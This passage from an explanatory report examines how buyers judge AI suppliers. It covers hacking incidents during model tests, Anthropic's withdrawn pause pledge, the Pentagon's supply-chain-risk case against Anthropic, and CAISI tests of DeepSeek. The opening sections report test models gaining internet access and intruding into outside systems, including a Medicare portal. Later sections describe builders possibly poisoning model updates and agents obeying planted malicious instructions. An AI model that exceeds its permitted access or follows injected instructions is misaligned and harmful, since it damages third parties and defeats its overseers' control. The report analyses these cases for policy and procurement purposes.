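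The AI Security Institute also lost control of its tests, although it is a public body and doesn't depend on developers for income. It had deliberately given the models internet access, but without clear instructions on how they could use it. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In Irregular's tests, the earliest intrusion happened in April, and nobody noticed until late July. For a hospital choosing an outside tester, how quickly the tester catches its own mistakes may matter more than how well known it is.

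### What happened to the companies afterwards

There is little public evidence that customers left. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. He gave no figures, and a company can care more about security and still renew its contract.

OpenAI's revenue kept growing. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) gave the annual rate in mid-August, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, gave a much higher one at the end of September. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model between those dates, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the incidents reduced its sales. The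 Medicare case had been public for only a few days when Axios published its figure.

Customers may also have had good reason to stay. The models involved in the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models to summarise notes would learn something about the company's monitoring from the incidents, but very little about how often the summaries omit a patient's allergies.

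Governments reacted more visibly. Two days after Meta's case became public, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a long list of questions, including when it had detected the activity, whom it had told and whether there had been earlier incidents. The senator also thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings. Google could not have received a similar letter then because its cases were still secret. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

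The Australian government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether OpenAI's agent broke the law. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers described the damage as minor, so the strong reaction seems to be due more to the intrusion itself and the delay than to what the agent saw.

The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading AI companies became public in late September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It is therefore not included in this list of consequences.

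### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for developing dangerous models, removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. An earlier Semafor article, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

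The argument for Anthropic's change to its pledge is that a pause by one careful developer does little good if less careful competitors carry on, and may do harm if they take the lead. Critics, including reviewers for the AI Safety Index, saw a company abandoning a commitment as it became hard to keep. Both views can be right. A pledge is informative because it binds the developer even when it is hard to keep, and the new version lets Anthropic continue in those circumstances.

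The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old one, they could at least use published tests to argue about whether safeguards were adequate. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, and to check that decision, outsiders would need to know what its competitors have not yet released.

Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether its care has declined. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI shut down all work on its research prototype on 25 July. Neither company was acting on a public pledge to pause. But these were limited halts after models had already done harm, while the old pledge was meant to stop development beforehand. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called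 for an industry-wide slowdown in September. His call is consistent with a belief that pauses work only if everyone takes part, but it gives a buyer no assurance about what Anthropic will do if other developers refuse.

### Staff who leave and owners who arrive

NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. By Spence's condition, giving up shares makes such a warning more credible as a sign of what the person believes, though not as evidence that the belief is correct, because it would be an expensive way to seek attention. ETV Bharat mentions that Anthropic reported its fourth hacking case after a researcher had resigned over safety, but doesn't claim that the resignation prompted the report.

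One resignation is also poor evidence about a whole team. Large companies lose people all the time, and satisfied colleagues seldom announce that they are staying. A buyer would learn more from finding out what the person did and who took over the work. If the engineer who investigates missing allergies leaves the hospital's supplier and nobody replaces them, the hospital has lost part of what made the supplier trustworthy, even if the engineer left without complaint.

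In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Hugging Face had earned some trust in July by announcing its break-in three days after the attack ended, before it knew who was responsible. That decision is evidence about the people who made it and the owners they answered to at the time. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that publish models on the site, so it might handle an embarrassing incident at one of these customers differently. Users can check whether the same security staff remain and whether they can still disclose incidents on their own authority.

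SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had a more immediate effect. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Even if all of Cursor's programmers had stayed, its customers would still have faced losing a major component because of who owned the company. Tadelis's models of tradeable names concern buyers who don't know that the owner has changed, but this change put the product's supply chain at risk even though it was public.

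### How long a good record lasts

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the hospital's two suppliers, that the hospital should put the chance of a hidden defect at 1% for a builder with a good record and 10% for an unknown one. Suppose also that each year there is a 20% chance that a change in owner, policy or key staff makes the old record worthless, and that the hospital wouldn't hear about it. After one year, the hospital should put the chance of a defect at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. That rises to about 5.4% after three years and about 7% after five.

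These rates are invented, but the first step is large enough to matter. With a test that caught only 30% of defects, 2.8% was roughly the most the hospital could accept before testing, so a single year without news would cancel the whole benefit of the supplier's good reputation.

A change at a developer seldom makes its whole record worthless at once. A new owner may keep the engineers but change what they are allowed to disclose. A rewritten policy affects the promises in it but leaves old contracts in force. Changes also make bad records less informative. Irregular's failure in the spring is weaker evidence about its current tests if it has really cut off internet access.

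A contract clause requiring the supplier to give notice of such changes would slow the decay. If the supplier complies, the estimate stays near 1% after a year without a notice, and the hospital can use any notice to identify which part of the record it has to check again.

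## Government decisions and court cases that turn on who the builder is

If a US government agency decides that a supplier is a "supply-chain risk", it can keep the supplier's products out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. The department made two designations, each under a different statute. By the end of September, one court had struck down the first and another had upheld the second.

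Claude's abilities were hardly in dispute. Three days before he announced the ban, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The courts had to decide what the government may conclude from which company controls a model and how that company behaves.

### The two statutes

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

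| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency must find, in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
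| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Where the supplier can object | Anthropic sued in a federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 probably omits a requirement to warn targets because Congress expected most of them to be foreign actors with no constitutional right to a warning. The Secretary must instead explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Under § 4713, a supplier has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Neither statute requires an agency to test the product.

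The best-known precedents involved foreign companies. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and Congress then banned it from federal systems. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer and receives constant updates, and officials feared that the Russian government could make the company misuse that access. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, accepting that Congress could act to prevent harm without proof that Kaspersky had done any. In 2018 Congress also restricted federal purchases of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and a federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's similar challenge in 2020.

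In both cases, the worry was that a foreign government might exploit the builder's control over its product. Anthropic also had control over its product, but there was no foreign government that might exploit it.

### How the dispute over Claude began

The Pentagon had previously treated Anthropic as a trustworthy supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. It had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

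In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance laws did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

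Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic told the military it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to another supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState reports that Anthropic put press articles in the court record that identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

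On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the determination behind the § 4713 designation only on 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

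### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. She held that the statute concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, so a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly arguing over contract terms.

The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, a warning Michael had given in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. According to court evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot change a model or shut it down once it is running on military systems. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

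The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from its competitors. Many of the military's software suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update. As evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so, the government cited the company's public statements and its questions about how the military used Claude.

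Lin found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons why the risk had grown. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to an agreement.

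Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is less conclusive evidence than she thought. She considered it inconsistent with a fear of sabotage, because it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. But a buyer can reasonably think that a supplier is both essential and unreliable, and an unreliable supplier poses the greatest risk when the buyer can't easily replace it.

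She also noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a defect planted by Anthropic. That was a fair conclusion from the record, but it doesn't show that the tests would work, since the AuditBench investigator missed most hidden behaviours in ordinary conversation. Her stronger point is that Anthropic's competitors could hide a defect too.

The order also covers how much warning a supplier should get. In a recent case brought by Hesai, a company on the government's list of Chinese military companies, the D.C. Circuit had required notice and a chance to respond before such a listing unless there was a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. A reply from Anthropic might also have helped the Pentagon, because Lin found that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's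 technology works" (quoted in Mondaq), which the company could easily have corrected.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Lin (2026) had explained in her injunction of 26 March that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. But it could not make its contractors boycott the company in work unrelated to the military. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's order.

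### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of AI purchases during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model remained unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

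On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The central issue was the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Katsas read it more broadly, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState reports that he called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. He added that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". On this reading, an agency acting under § 4713 has to show only what a supplier can do to its product, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

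Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis critical of the ruling, describes the rest of the reasoning. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The majority also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. It excused the lack of advance notice because the situation was urgent, with the war in Iran beginning within days of the dispute. It also found that the lack of notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company could respond later and its answers did not change Hegseth's mind.

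The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since only § 3252 mentions an adversary. Their findings about why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit agreed that those statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation. It attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations.

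Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits the word "not" by mistake, since meeting the definition would be a strange reason to dissent.

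On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

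Such requests rarely succeed, but this one may have a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

Until it does, the § 4713 designation remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, directly or indirectly, report that use and perhaps stop it. This would be difficult for a contractor whose suppliers don't name their base models, so even an exclusion based on the builder's identity depends on good supply-chain records.

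### Chinese models

Several governments have restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek for reasons closer to those in the Kaspersky case. In early 2025 Australia banned its products from government devices, Taiwan barred government agencies from using them, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent.

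The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models against models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick for evading safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American ones.

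CAISI's parent department promotes American AI, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests. The results apply only to the versions tested, but they are evidence about what the models do, which anyone with the weights can check. Other worries about Chinese models depend on inferences about the builder, and it helps to ask which of them would remain if a buyer ran the published weights on its own machines.

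| Worry | Main evidence | If the buyer runs the weights itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys malicious instructions in a document | Tests of the model | Remains, unless the buyer adds protection |
| It repeats official Chinese claims | Tests of the model | Remains, though further training may reduce it |
| The Chinese government obtains the buyer's data | Where the company stores data, and its duties under Chinese law | Disappears if the machines can't send data out |
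| The builder changes the model after the buyer has tested it | The builder's control of its own service | Disappears until the buyer installs a new version |
| The builder has planted a hidden defect on the government's orders | Its duties under Chinese law | Remains |

The legal inference rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. DeepSeek's staff may be unable to refuse or to tell customers what they have done, so their good character offers limited reassurance. The law doesn't show that any company has handed over data or planted a defect. Buyers outside the United States can make a similar but weaker inference about American builders, which must also obey orders for data. Anthropic was at least able to refuse its government publicly and take it to court, though doing so harmed the company considerably.

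A government can therefore reasonably ban DeepSeek's app while allowing its staff to run the weights on an isolated machine. If the hospital ran them that way, it would no longer have to worry about patients' notes reaching China, but it would still have to test for the faults that CAISI found, and it could not rule out a hidden defect. A ban by name can also miss models built on Chinese ones, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Governments cannot assume that a country label will make people sceptical of what a model says. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a Chinese label did not detectably weaken a chatbot's arguments.

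When Claude runs on military systems, or an open-weights model runs on the buyer's own machines, the builder can no longer reach the model, so its only influence is from training. A buyer who excludes just one of the two models because of that influence needs some reason to think its builder is more likely to have misused it.

### Control as a reason to exclude a builder

Control over the builder is a risk that capability tests can't rule out. The D.C. Circuit was right that good intentions don't remove this risk, because intentions and owners can change.

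Every supplier of a trained model has this control, so having it doesn't make one supplier look more dangerous than another. By Bayes' rule, a fact is evidence of danger only if it is more common among dangerous suppliers than among safe ones. All the large developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a developer that trained its model to refuse nothing would still have shaped how it functions. If training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude any developer.

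Besides applying the definition, an agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do. Defenders of the ruling could argue that these requirements could spare most suppliers. That would be a good argument if courts examined the findings closely, but the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's objections to them, and Lin found nothing in the record of the § 3252 designation to show that the Pentagon had considered milder measures.

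A wartime failure could do so much damage that even a small chance of one seems unacceptable. But replacing a supplier helps only if the new one is less likely to fail, and the Pentagon will probably replace one black box with another. Suppose a failure would cost 10,000 units and replacing the supplier would cost 20. If replacement eliminated the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above 0.2%. If it only lowered the chance from 0.3% to 0.2%, it would prevent an expected loss of 10, half of what it costs. Whatever the true figures are, the Pentagon needs evidence about the difference between suppliers, which control alone can't provide.

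A supplier's motive is hard to judge from a contract dispute. A foreign agent planning sabotage would probably accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposed, to avoid attention. Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 is a saboteur, and that saboteurs openly refuse terms 10% of the time while honest suppliers refuse 30% of the time. A refusal would then lower the chance of sabotage to about one in 3,000. The Pentagon seems to have had a different kind of saboteur in mind, a company so committed to its principles that it would secretly enforce them after losing the argument. If one supplier in 1,000 is a company like that, and such companies refuse terms 90% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance to about three in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why both sides could see the refusal as evidence for their view. The government offered little support for its view beyond the refusal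 and Anthropic's public criticism.

An open refusal is a different risk from sabotage and is easier to manage, because staff can find most trained refusals by trying the tasks in advance and can then choose another model for those tasks. In an interview of 20 November, described in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out things the Pentagon needs, including weapons development. But RedState, in its account of the ruling, says Anthropic permits weapons development. Even if Michael is right about the terms, he was describing a product that doesn't suit the buyer, which is normally a reason to buy something else.

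There is a case for giving the Pentagon wide discretion even if Anthropic isn't a saboteur. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses of something the military can't do without. This is a serious objection if Anthropic expected commanders to phone for an exception. Tests can show what a model will refuse, but not whether its builder will answer the phone or how the builder will interpret an ambiguous limit during an attack. Lin took the suggestion to phone as an offer of flexibility, and it may have been one, but the military could reasonably reject an arrangement that depended on that flexibility.

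Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made another argument after the April ruling. He said control of the military belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Judges also have access to less intelligence than the Pentagon does, and mistakes about weapons can be irreversible, while courts can often repair a company's financial losses. These are good reasons to let the Pentagon choose its suppliers freely, which Lin's ruling already allowed, but weaker reasons to let it officially label a supplier it dislikes as a security risk.

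The strongest practical argument for that further power concerns subcontractors, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude but may still receive it inside another company's product. Lin replied that the memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to have ways of dealing with it. The Pentagon could also forbid Claude in specified systems by contract, which would give it most of the protection without a finding about Anthropic's trustworthiness.

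Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the government in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. Those warnings apply to frontier models in general, so they don't explain why the Pentagon should trust a competitor that says less about the same dangers.

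Critics of the ruling worry about how broadly its reasoning could apply. CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief on Anthropic's side, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could now exclude a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. A court might hold that exclusion isn't necessary in such a case, but a supplier could only find out by risking a designation.

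A few limits would keep the criterion useful without condemning every builder. An agency could be required to name the specific way it fears the supplier will use its control, explain why the likely replacement is safer, and show why it can't freeze a tested version and keep a second supplier ready. Someone who isn't negotiating with the supplier should write the assessment, for the same reason a buyer discounts test results reported by the builder. The supplier should see the assessment before the decision wherever secrecy and time allow. In Anthropic's case, secrecy was not much of an obstacle, since the government later filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

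These limits matter to other buyers because a designation is itself a trust signal. The surviving designation rests on Anthropic's ability to shape its own models, and every competing builder has the same control over its own. Neither ruling concerns how well Claude summarises patient notes, but a hospital that read only the words "supply-chain risk" might think that the government had found a defect in Claude. Suppliers will also draw conclusions from the case. Anthropic told the Pentagon in advance that it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and buyers should want such warnings. If builders come to expect exclusion for giving them, some will accept the contract without disclosing their doubts.
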